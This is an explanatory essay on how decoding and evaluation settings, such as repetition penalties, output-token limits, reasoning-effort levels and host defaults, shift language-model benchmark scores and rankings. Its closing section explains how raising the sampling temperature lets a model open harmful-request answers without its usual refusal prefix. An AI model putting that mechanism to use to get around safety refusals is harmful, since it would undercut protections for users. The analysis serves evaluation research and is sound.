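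Ollama has since changed this default to 1.0, perhaps recently, because Hollows's survey of source code still listed 1.1 in July 2026. For some models, readers may not be able to tell whether a penalty was active even when an old score is reported with a version number. Ollama's change log for March 2026 shows that "token history sampling parameters", apparently the penalties, were added to the program that runs its models and removed nine days later. Since version 0.30, announced in *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026), Ollama has run GGUF models through llama.cpp, which does apply penalties. A penalty setting that previously had no effect could therefore start to work after an upgrade.

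### One name, several rules

Two engines that apply a repetition penalty of 1.1 may penalise different tokens. Hugging Face's code counts every token in the input sequence, including the prompt. vLLM counts the prompt for its repetition penalty but only the answer for its presence and frequency penalties. According to Aleph Alpha's *Model settings*, its presence and frequency penalties also cover only the answer unless the user chooses to include the prompt. On a mathematics benchmark, the prompt contains the numbers in the question, so an engine that counts the prompt penalises those numbers from the first token of the answer.

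Engines also apply the penalty to different lengths of text. Transformers penalises tokens from the whole text, while llama.cpp and Ollama by default consider only the last 64. The short window did more harm in Hollows's JSON test, where llama.cpp with a factor of 1.3 produced 12% valid answers with its default window and 29% without that limit. Hollows attributes this to the short window concentrating the penalty on recent punctuation that the format requires. A longer window presumably also penalises more of the wrong tokens that compete with that punctuation. Hollows also found a bug in how llama.cpp handled a window of −1, which its documentation says covers the full context. The program turned the value into 0 and silently disabled the penalty.

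The order of operations matters for subtractive penalties. According to *Sampling parameters*, the documentation of the engine mistral.rs, the engine applies penalties last, after temperature and truncation. At temperature 0.5, the logits of "48" and "49" in the example become 20 and 18.4, so "48" still has the higher logit after a presence penalty of 1. If the engine subtracted the penalty before applying temperature, "49" would have the higher logit.

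Transformers uses one name for two multiplicative penalties. Its beam search applies the factor to log-probabilities, while greedy decoding and sampling apply it to raw logits. In the example, the log-probability version would need a factor above 3 to make "49" win. The standard generation function in Transformers has no presence penalty, so researchers using it can't directly follow a developer's advice to set one. *LLM Sampling Parameters Guide* listed no support for any of these penalties in MLX, Apple's framework for running models on its own chips.

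### When a penalty helps

In its Qwen3 model cards, Alibaba's Qwen team recommends trying a presence penalty between 0 and 2 if the model repeats endlessly. The team warns that higher values may occasionally make the model mix languages and may slightly reduce its performance. The mixing probably occurs because the penalty lowers the probability of words the model has already used, but not of their equivalents in other languages.

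The loop example in the previous section shows why the advice can work. The token that continued the loop had a logit 2 higher than the token that escaped it, which at temperature 0.6 gave a 3.4% chance of escape per cycle. A presence penalty of 1.5 cuts this lead to 0.5 and raises the chance to 30%, if the escaping token has not yet appeared in the text. The penalty would not help under greedy decoding, because the looping token would still have the higher logit. It also would not help much late in a loop if the lead has grown to 6, because the remaining lead of 4.5 gives a chance of escape of about 0.06% per cycle. A frequency penalty grows with each repetition and would eventually overcome even a large lead, but by then it would also have suppressed the digits and punctuation that the answer needs.

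Ollama's release notes for version 0.17.5, reposted by Package Updates on Cloudron's forum, list a fix for Qwen 3.5 models that repeated themselves "due to no presence penalty". Two users, neither of whom ran a controlled test, reported different results with multiplicative penalties. In *Gemma4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user whose Gemma 4 model looped while reasoning got good results after adjusting the repeat penalty. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, the other user tried a factor of 1.1 at temperature 0.4, but the model still repeated itself once the context reached about 30,000 tokens.

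Some models may not need a repetition penalty. *LZ Penalty* (2025), which proposes an alternative penalty based on information theory, observes that recent frontier chat models mostly do without one, even under greedy decoding. The reasoning models that loop at temperature 0 are an exception. In *DISABLE REPEAT PENALTY or set = 1.0*, a discussion of GLM-4.7-Flash, a user found that two compressed versions fairly reliably avoided loops with the penalty off.

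Moonshot AI fixes the presence and frequency penalties at 0 for Kimi K2.6, so an evaluator who runs the model through Moonshot's interface can't apply a presence penalty of 1.5 to both it and Qwen3. Moonshot doesn't explain this choice, and it isn't evidence that the penalties harm the model. Setting the penalty to 0 for both models would make the requests match, but Qwen3 might then lose points to repetition loops that its developer has told users how to reduce.

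## Output-token limits and answers cut short

An answer stuck in a loop usually runs until it reaches the output-token limit, but ordinary answers reach the limit too, especially on hard questions. The engine then stops mid-answer, and most harnesses mark the answer wrong.

### What can stop an answer

The output-token limit applies only to the text the model generates, while the context window limits the prompt and output combined. With a 4,096-token context window and a 3,500-token prompt, the output can't exceed 596 tokens, however high the output limit is. According to a reply in *Output truncated without reason*, a thread on vLLM's forum, an answer cut off by the context window can carry the same label as one cut off by the output limit.

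A reasoning budget limits only the reasoning. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes one way to enforce it. A program counts the reasoning tokens, and when the count reaches the budget, it sets every logit to minus infinity except that of the marker that ends the reasoning. The model can then still write an answer, whereas an output limit reached during the reasoning would end the response without one.

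Hidden reasoning normally counts towards the output limit and can use all of it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, Lifan reported getting an empty reply because the model had used its entire limit of 3,072 tokens on reasoning. Lifan had already raised the limit from 2,048 and set the reasoning effort to low. Verma ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens. The reasoning used the whole limit every time, and accuracy was 8.4%.

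Interfaces return a field called the finish reason, which records why generation ended. "Stop" normally means the model ended the answer itself, and "length" means it reached a limit. An example in the documentation of Fireworks AI, a model host, shows a reply marked "length" after 4,096 generated tokens.

### How harnesses score an unfinished answer

The simplest rule is to count every answer marked "length" as wrong. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) uses this rule for its main results. Some harnesses instead search the incomplete text for something that looks like an answer, so they sometimes give credit for a number in the reasoning.

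In an example from *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model had to count the integer solutions of an equation. It correctly calculated 51 + 67 − 1 = 117, but as it stated its conclusion, the 8,192-token limit cut the final number off after "11". The harness found no answer in the required format and marked the question wrong. A harness that takes the last number in the text would have extracted 11 and also marked the question wrong.

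Some harnesses resend the question if the answer is unfinished. If the model samples its answers, this gives it another chance to produce a shorter one, so the score no longer measures one attempt per question.

### How many points a limit costs

Suppose a model would score $S$ with unlimited room. A limit cuts off a share $c$ of its answers, and a share $r$ of those would have been right. The finished answers stay the same, because the limit doesn't change any token before the cut. If the harness counts every unfinished answer as wrong, the score becomes

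$$S_{\text{limited}} = S - c \times r$$

If the limit cuts off 15% of a model's answers and 60% of those would have been right, its score drops 9 points, for example from 80% to 71%. Excluding the unfinished answers gives a score of 71 out of 85, or 83.5%, which is too high because the excluded questions were harder for the model.

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested the small reasoning model Qwen3.5-4B on the science test GPQA-Diamond. A limit of 16k tokens (16,384) cut off 16.7% of the answers, and the model scored 69.0%. A 32k limit cut off only 0.5%, and the score was 78.1%. About 56% of the answers that needed more than 16k tokens were therefore right, compared with 83% of those that finished within 16k. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Hochlehnert and colleagues likewise found that longer answers were more often wrong, even when complete.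 An evaluator who assumes that unfinished answers would have been right as often as finished ones will overestimate how much the limit lowered the score.

If the harness searches unfinished answers and marks a share $t$ of them correct, the loss shrinks to $c \times (r - t)$. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B with reasoning on finished 37.4% of its GSM8K answers within 512 tokens, and 99.0% of those were right. The harness also found a correct number in 31.8% of the unfinished answers, so the score was $0.374 \times 99.0 + 0.626 \times 31.8$, or 56.9%. It would have been about 37% if unfinished answers had received no credit, so two harnesses could give the same text scores 20 points apart.

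### Scores at different limits

Zavidnyi and colleagues report scores for Qwen3.5-4B on three benchmarks at output limits from 2k to 64k tokens. The AIME questions come from 2024 and 2025, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The table lists each score, with the share of answers cut off in brackets.

| Limit | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 1.1% (100%) | 3.7% (96%) | 2.7% (97%) |
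| 8k | 7.8% (95%) | 30.3% (67%) | 17.5% (82%) |
| 16k | 38.9% (67%) | 69.0% (17%) | 27.8% (71%) |
| 32k | 65.6% (33%) | 78.1% (0.5%) | 41.9% (52%) |
| 64k | 78.3% (7%) | 78.3% (0%) | 44.4% (45%) |

The AIME shares and scores seem to come from separate sets of answers, since at 8k more answers were right than finished. On GPQA-Diamond, the score stops rising once nearly every answer fits within the limit. On LiveCodeBench, a 64k limit still cuts off 45% of the answers, so the score of 44.4% may understate what the model can do. No single limit in the table suits all three benchmarks equally well.

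A high limit adds little computation if most answers are short. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K without reasoning and raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, and accuracy stayed at about 93%. Accuracy was still 92% with a limit of 512 tokens but fell to 52% at 256.

Other studies found the same effect with newer or larger models. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) compared limits of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In its main experiment, the higher limit greatly reduced invalid answers and raised overall accuracy, while accuracy among valid answers hardly changed. This suggests the improvement came from answers that the lower limit would have cut short.

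A limit can also create a false pattern in the results. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 binary additions of increasing size, with medium reasoning effort, and counted unfinished answers as wrong. The limit cut off 3% to 25% of answers, depending on the input format, mostly at intermediate sizes. As a result, accuracy did not fall steadily as the problems grew in three of the four formats. Excluding unfinished answers would have raised accuracy at some intermediate sizes by up to 58 points. Without the finish reasons, a reader might have attributed this pattern to how the model adds.

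### Why limits change rankings

The same output-token limit cuts off more answers on hard benchmarks and from models that reason at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used a limit of 32,768 tokens for eight models. On MATH-500, it cut off less than 1% of any model's answers. On AIME, it cut off 7% to 11% for the four reasoning models and 0.3% to 7% for the others.

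*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* measured how output-token limits affect model rankings. It tested six large models on 1,288 mathematics problems with a limit of 256K tokens, high enough to have no practical effect. It then calculated each model's score at lower limits by counting any answer that exceeded the limit as wrong. The scores below are percentages of all the problems.

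| Model | Average length in tokens | 256K | 32K | 16K | 8K | 2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2 | 80.0 | 55.9 | 38.5 | 7.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4,844 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8,619 | 89.4 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 27.7 |

When the output-token limit is ample, Qwen-3.6-Plus leads Gemini-3-Flash by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance, but at a 32K limit it trails by more than 11 points. Step-Flash has the highest score of the six models at 2K, 40.9%, but the lowest at 256K. A model's average answer length does not fully predict how many points it loses under a tighter limit. Step-Flash writes longer answers on average than Qwen3-Next, but more of its answers to easy problems fit within 2K.

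Guedes de Souza and Panisson reran four open-weight models at each of seven output-token limits. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B led gpt-oss-20b by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but gpt-oss-20b led all the others at 1,024 tokens and above. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b led if unfinished answers counted as wrong, but Qwen3 32B led on the questions that all four models had finished.

They also conclude that a higher limit sometimes makes a model do worse. On 3% to 19% of the questions, a model got the answer right at one limit and wrong at a higher one, even though it had finished both times. But they used greedy decoding, and the limit doesn't affect the text before the cut, so if decoding were exact, an answer that finishes at a limit of 512 tokens would be identical at 4,096. The reversals are therefore more likely due to numerical differences between runs than to overthinking. In Verma's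 controlled runs, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed the final answer to only 7 of 1,319 questions.

The token limit can also reverse the ranking of two versions of the same model. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a limit of 4k tokens, so it learned to reason briefly. On AIME, the trained version scored 35.9% at a 4k limit, compared with 1.1% for the original, but at 64k it scored 48%, compared with 78% for the original. A developer who tested both versions only at 4k would report a large gain in mathematical ability, although much of the gain came from answers now fitting within the limit.

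Switching reasoning on can lower a score for the same reason. In Nie and colleagues' tests with a 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% on GSM8K without reasoning and 56.9% with it, and reasoning caught up only at 2,048 tokens. The drop was larger for a 27-billion-parameter model, from 95.5% to 18.4%, because it reasoned at greater length. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that a limit of 1,024 tokens lowered Phi-4-reasoning's score from 72% to 53%, while the ordinary Phi-4 scored 79% with answers of about 380 tokens. A harness with a limit set before reasoning models existed can therefore rank them below their non-reasoning counterparts.

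Long reasoning improves results on hard problems once the output-token limit is high enough to fit it. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) tested models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition. The gpt-oss models did worse than DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B at low token limits but better at higher ones. Qwen3-235B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens.

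### Default limits and hosts that cut answers short

If a request doesn't set a limit, the host may apply its own default instead of the engine's. In documentation from 2025, Fireworks AI gives a default of about 2,000 tokens and recommends raising it for long answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, it caps output at 4,096 tokens, even if the request sets a higher limit.

Moonshot AI's benchmarking guide for its own interface lists a default output limit of 32,768 tokens for Kimi K2.6 but recommends much higher limits for benchmarks.

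| Benchmark | Recommended limit |
|---|---|
| AIME 2026, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench v6 | 96k |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 256k |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 32k per step, 256k in total |
| BrowseComp | 48k per step, 256k in total |

The last two benchmarks test agents, which call the model many times during one task, so they limit both each call and the whole task. A paper that gives only "256k" for such a benchmark leaves out the limit on each call. The guide's summary recommends 128k for reasoning benchmarks, but its table recommends 96k for AIME 2026. Under either recommendation, a harness that relies on the default gives K2.6 at most about a third of the recommended tokens on AIME. Moonshot doesn't report how many points this takes off the score. For Qwen-3.6-Plus, another model that writes long answers, a limit of 32K lowered the score by 12 points.

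Setting the right limit in the request doesn't guarantee it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared hosts of several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond and found three different problems:

- SiliconFlow, Friendli and Cerebras cut answers off below the limit they advertised, even when the request set a higher one.
- AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (reached through OpenRouter) returned some empty or partial answers before any token limit.
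- Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras openly allowed too few tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI left such hosts out of the comparison for that model.

Some answers also hit Epoch AI's own ten-minute time limit. For this comparison, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong. For its published benchmark results, it normally repeats requests until no errors remain. The hosts may have fixed these problems since.

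An evaluator can often distinguish these cases by comparing the number of generated tokens with the requested limit. If a request allows 64,000 tokens and many answers stop with "length" at exactly 16,384, the host has almost certainly applied its own limit. If answers break off at many different lengths, a timeout or server fault is more likely. Lengths also vary when long prompts leave too little room in the context window, but then the prompt and output add up to the same total each time.

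### Is a cut-off answer the model's failure?

Token limits save money and time, since customers pay per token and shorter responses arrive faster, as OpenAI notes in its help pages. A company that can afford only 8,000 tokens per question would do better with Gemini-3-Flash than with Qwen-3.6-Plus, and the score at 8K is the right one for its decision. Guedes de Souza and Panisson argue that answering within a budget and answering with enough tokens are both legitimate things to measure. Results become misleading when a paper presents one as the other, or when the limit is a leftover default that doesn't reflect any real budget.

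Even under a real token budget, scoring every unfinished answer as zero can understate how useful the model is. Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning at the limit, inserted the marker that ends it, and gave the model a small extra token allowance to answer. They compared this with ordinary answers with the same total token allowance.

| Benchmark, at about 4k to 5k tokens | Ordinary answer | Forced answer |
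|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 5.3% | 19.8% |
| AIME | 0.6% | 9.4% |

On GPQA-Diamond, 60% is far above the 25% expected from guessing. In many cases, the model could already pick the right option when the limit cut off its reasoning. On AIME, most of the forced answers were wrong, so the model needed more tokens. Forcing an answer can also lower accuracy. Gemma4-E2B's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 40.6% to 37.5% at about 4k tokens.

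A higher token limit would not make every unfinished answer correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers close to their limit of 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, and a model stuck in a loop can reach any limit without answering. Verma advises evaluators who want to measure capability to raise the limit on a separate sample of questions until few answers reach it and the score levels off. Verma also recommends publishing the limit, the typical and longest answer lengths, the share of answers that reached the limit and the rules for stopping.

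An evaluator who runs the benchmark once with a generous limit and saves the length of every answer can calculate the score at any lower limit without running it again. This works only if the model's reasoning does not depend on the limit. In tests by Zavidnyi and colleagues, stating a budget of 4,000 tokens in the prompt reduced Qwen3.5-4B's average use only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400. If a model does adjust its reasoning to a stated budget, the evaluator would have to run each budget separately.

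## Reasoning-effort settings

Writing a token budget into the prompt doesn't reliably shorten a model's reasoning, and many newer models have a reasoning-effort setting for that purpose. Unlike an output-token limit, this setting can change what the model writes from the first token. It can also affect whether other settings work. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept.

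### Levels, budgets and adaptive reasoning

For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, a line of text in the system message, the block of instructions before the user's question, sets the effort level. The line gives the level as low, medium or high, and the model is trained to adjust the length of its reasoning to match. The host's software normally writes this line from a field in the request. The decoder doesn't enforce the level, so if the software writes the wrong one, the model follows it.

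Google's Gemini 2.5 models take a token budget instead, which ranges from 128 to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes the budget as a soft upper limit, and Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that a model may use more or fewer tokens than its budget, depending on the prompt. The budget is therefore looser than one that a program enforces by ending the reasoning.

Whether recent Claude models reason, and for how long, depends on both the request and the effort level. According to *Adaptive thinking*, AWS's guide to using Claude on Bedrock, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at low effort, may skip it on very simple ones at medium, and always reasons at high and above. Two questions sent at the same level can therefore use very different numbers of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort* adds that the level changes the prompt text the model receives, so Claude may receive its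 effort level in much the same way as gpt-oss does.

Model providers are phasing out token budgets. Anthropic's interface has rejected them since Opus 4.7, and Google recommends levels instead for Gemini 3 onwards. Unlike a budget, which is set in tokens, a level is a named setting with no unit.

### Why "high" on one model is not "high" on another

The developers don't define their effort levels in tokens. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes them as relative guidelines that don't guarantee a number of tokens, and Anthropic calls effort a behavioural signal. "High" is the top of three levels on Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the middle of five on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, below "xhigh" and "max".

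Even within one model family, the same effort level can mean different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and it tells customers to retest the levels after an upgrade instead of keeping their old setting. It describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks*, a news item about Anthropic's system card, reports that Opus 4.8 at low beat earlier Claude models at max on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Much of that improvement may come from a better model, so the scores don't show how the token amounts changed.

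Effort settings also differ in what they control. On Claude, lower effort also leads the model to make fewer tool calls and combine several operations into one. Anthropic warns that in long agent tasks at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. On an agent benchmark, a lower level can therefore change which steps the model takes as well as how long it reasons about them.

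OpenAI also offers GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models in standard and "pro" modes. At every effort level, pro mode does more work for each answer than standard mode. A paper that reports "GPT-6 Sol, medium" without the mode therefore omits part of the setting.

### What runs when nobody sets a level

The defaults below come from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's documentation, with two exceptions. The source for gpt-oss is Databricks, which hosts the model. The source for Gemini 4 Neon is AiSeek's *Google、Gemini 4 Neonを発表 xhigh設定で総合3位* (2026), a news summary of Google's announcement.

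| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6 Astra | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 4 Neon | include high and xhigh | high |
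| Gemini 3.7 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium, high | high |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | four, from minimal to high | minimal |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | low, medium, high | medium |

OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 models lists medium as the default for GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra but lists no default for GPT-6 Astra. Many open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, have no reasoning-effort levels.

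An evaluator who runs every model in the table "at default settings" compares some models at high reasoning effort with others at medium or minimal. The default can also change between versions. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* reference page, OpenAI models before GPT-5.1 default to medium, but GPT-5.1 defaults to none. If a harness omitted the setting, switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have turned reasoning off without any change to the harness's code. By GPT-5.5 the default was medium again. Google lowered its default from high on Gemini 3 Flash to medium on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Anthropic made the same change between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

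A second Claude default, whether the model reasons at all, mattered even more. Opus 4.8 reasoned only if the request turned reasoning on, while Opus 5 reasons by default. The effort setting works with or without reasoning, so a log can correctly show "high" effort for an Opus 4.8 run in which the model never reasoned. If the same request then goes to Opus 5, part of any improvement comes from reasoning being on.

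The default can also depend on the product. All Things How reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, set Opus 4.7 to xhigh by default, while Anthropic's API defaulted to high. A benchmark run through the API without an effort level would therefore have tested the model at a lower setting than most Claude Code users had. According to the Gemini API guide, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite doesn't reason unless a budget is set, but according to Google Cloud's documentation, it reasons for up to 8,192 tokens by default. Either the two services differ or one of the pages is wrong.

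AWS's table, which covers Opus 5.5, marks high as the default effort level, but Anthropic gives medium as the default for that model. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by sending the level explicitly.

### How far effort moves scores

The effect depends heavily on the task. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b at two effort levels on new problems written by mathematicians. The Mini set runs from school olympiads to early graduate courses, and the Challenge set is close to research level. A third set consists of flawed questions, which contradict themselves, lack an assumption or have no unique answer, and the model gets credit only for pointing out the flaw. Scores are pass@3 percentages, and the temperature was the same throughout.

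| Effort | Token limit | Mini (702 questions) | Challenge (340) | Flawed questions (99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 16,384 | 75.2 | 18.5 | 60.6 |
| High | 16,384 | 76.8 | 26.5 | 52.5 |
| High | 81,920 | 80.9 | 29.7 | 55.6 |

On the Challenge set, the model solved 27 more questions at high effort than at medium, too many to be due to chance. On the easier Mini set, it solved 11 more out of 702, which could be due to chance. More effort helps most when the model still has reasoning left to do.

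The last row shows that effort and the output-token limit interact. At high effort, raising the limit added 4.1 points on Mini, more than raising effort from medium to high had added. An evaluator who used only the smaller limit would have concluded that effort makes little difference on Mini. But Son and colleagues did not run medium effort with the larger limit, so we can't tell from the table how much high effort adds when both levels have enough tokens. They also don't report token counts for the two levels, so we don't know how many more tokens the extra points required.

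The model spotted eight fewer of the 99 flawed questions at high effort than at medium, and it stayed below its medium score even with the larger limit. The difference could be chance, so it doesn't show that more effort does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. Longer reasoning may give a model more opportunity to find some answer to a question that has none, though Son and colleagues leave the cause to future work. The scoring is also lenient, because the model only has to notice a flaw in one of three attempts.

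Son and colleagues followed each developer's recommendations, running GPT-5 at medium effort and Gemini 3 Pro at its default, which Google Cloud lists as high. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 on the Challenge set by 44.1% to 40.9%. Going from medium to high raised gpt-oss-120b's score by more than twice that gap. GPT-5 might have gained more or less, but a three-point lead is weak evidence of which model is better when the two ran at different effort levels.

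Returns seem to shrink at the highest effort settings. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 reaches most of its capability at the high setting, that gains above high are uneven, and that max often improves only slightly on xhigh at a higher cost. For Opus 4.7, it warns that max can lead to overthinking on tasks with a fixed output format. Anthropic earns money from every token, so its advice to use fewer is more believable than advice to use more would be. *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026), a developer's review that draws on scores and costs from the SimpleBench benchmark, likewise finds that xhigh is rarely worth its extra cost over high.

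### When the level never reaches the model

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond at all three effort levels through several hosts, with four runs each. On one host, Amazon Bedrock, the model scored the same at low, medium and high. The requests went through OpenRouter, and the correct level did not reach Bedrock. An evaluator who had tested only high effort on Bedrock would have noticed at most a lower score than elsewhere, and might have blamed quantization.

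Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored the `reasoning.effort` field for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although the `verbosity` field did set Claude's effort. Two harnesses using different fields could therefore both request "low" for Opus 4.7, and one would get it while the other got the default, high. A researcher who tested every level with `reasoning.effort` would have measured the same level each time, and the flat results would have looked like evidence that the model gains nothing from reasoning longer. The fix created a smaller problem, because the same code can give different scores before and after that date.

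A router can also change the effort level instead of dropping it. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a router called AI Gateway that has one effort setting for models from all developers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Google and Vertex Reasoning*, the router passes "low" to Gemini 3 models unchanged but converts every other level to "high". A request for "minimal" therefore produces more reasoning than a request for "low". Users can avoid this by setting Google's own field instead.

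### How to detect a setting that does nothing

Benchmark scores are a poor way to check whether the reasoning-effort setting reached the model. In Epoch AI's trials of gpt-oss at high effort, GPQA-Diamond scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. That noise can easily mask an effect of a few points, and on an easy benchmark the true effect may be close to zero.

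Token counts show the difference much sooner. The evaluator sends the same questions at low and at high effort and compares the number of reasoning tokens. If $n_q^{\text{low}}$ and $n_q^{\text{high}}$ are the counts for question $q$, the typical ratio over $N$ questions is

$$r = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \ln \frac{n_q^{\text{high}}}{n_q^{\text{low}}}\right)$$

If the setting has no effect, $r$ should be close to 1. Suppose the lengths of repeated answers to one question typically vary by about a third, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 in log length. With 20 questions and one answer at each level, a setting with no effect would then give an $r$ between 0.83 and 1.20 in 95% of tests. A setting that doubled the reasoning would give about 2. Forty requests are enough to distinguish the two cases, far fewer than a comparison of scores would need.

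OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens in each response's usage data, and Google reports it in a field called `thoughtsTokenCount`. The length of the visible reply can't replace these counts. On Opus 5, lower effort reduces the reasoning without reliably shortening the reply, so an evaluator who counted words in the reply could wrongly conclude that the setting had no effect. Reasoning summaries can't replace the counts either, because Google's levels apply to the full reasoning and not to the summary.

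The test needs hard questions because adaptive models may skip reasoning on simple ones. If the reasoning-token count is zero at low effort, the formula doesn't work, and the evaluator can use total output tokens instead. The output-token limit must be high enough that answers don't all stop at it, since they would then have the same length whatever the effort.

The test should cover every level that the benchmark will use. On Vercel's router, comparing only low with high would show a clear difference for Gemini 3 models and miss the fact that the medium setting is never passed to them. Sending the questions again with no level set also helps identify the default. Anthropic says that omitting the setting gives exactly the same behaviour as requesting the default, so the level with matching token counts is probably the default on that route.

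### Equal cost or equal label

Because the labels have no common unit, comparing two models at "high" can amount to comparing a cheap run with an expensive one. A developer could also raise its score at "high" simply by letting the model reason for longer at that level. The alternative is to compare models at equal cost. Suppose two models have these results on a benchmark:

| Model | Score at medium | Cost per question | Score at high | Cost per question |
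|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10 cents | 76% | 30 cents |
| B | 67% | 4 cents | 74% | 11 cents |

Model A scores higher than Model B at both medium and high effort. But for someone who can spend about 10 cents per question, the options are A at medium and B at high, and B at high scores four points higher.

Anthropic advises customers who are considering running its small model, Haiku 5.5, at xhigh or max effort to compare it with the larger Sonnet 5.5 on performance, cost and speed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra got better results than earlier models in several evaluations at a lower estimated cost per task, despite its higher price per token, because it used substantially fewer tokens. Comparing only token prices or effort labels would not have shown this.

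The usual objection to comparing models at equal cost is that users choose an effort label, not a price, and can't know what an answer will cost until the model has finished it. Anthropic's chat app marks one effort level as the default for each model. Many people presumably never change it, so a score at that level describes the performance they get.

The objection is right about people who keep a setting, but it doesn't justify comparing all models at the same effort label. If most users stay with the default, the relevant comparison is between the models at their own defaults, which are medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. For a company that tests several effort levels before it buys, comparing models at equal cost is better.

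Cost also has weaknesses as a yardstick. If the developer of model A cut its price by two thirds, A at high effort would cost 10 cents and would lead B again, although neither model had changed. The price of an open-weight model also varies by host. Counting tokens avoids the problem of price changes, but models divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. Two adaptive models with the same average can also distribute their tokens differently, since one may use most of them on the hardest questions while the other spreads them evenly. A cap on cost or tokens would defeat the purpose of a safety test meant to measure what a model could do at its most capable.

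An evaluator can serve all these readers by publishing the score, average number of tokens and cost at each level. This multiplies the cost of the evaluation by the number of levels, so it may only be practical to test two or three. Each score also needs to appear with the token count and cost from the same level. In AiSeek's summary of Google's announcement, Gemini 4 Neon's score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is at xhigh, but its cost per task, 32% less than that of the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, is at high. A reader could mistakenly take both figures as describing Neon at a single setting.

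## How decoding settings move refusal scores

Many refusal benchmarks mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Decoding settings affect the results on both kinds, but they usually change individual answers more than the overall score, since some of the changes cancel out.

### Why the opening words matter

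Refusals tend to begin the same way. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding. The model refused 91, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". A refusal is by far the most likely continuation after those words, while the model will probably answer if its response begins with "Here is". Earlier research that the paper cites found that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer.

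Temperature affects how often the model picks another opening. Suppose that at the first token, the refusal opening has a logit 5 higher than an opening that answers the request, and all other tokens are negligible. If the software applies temperature before top-p, the chance of the answering opening is:

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0% |
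| 2 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

At temperature 1, the refusal opening has a probability of 99.3%, so top-p sampling excludes the competing opening. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers that probability to 92.4%, so top-p keeps both openings.

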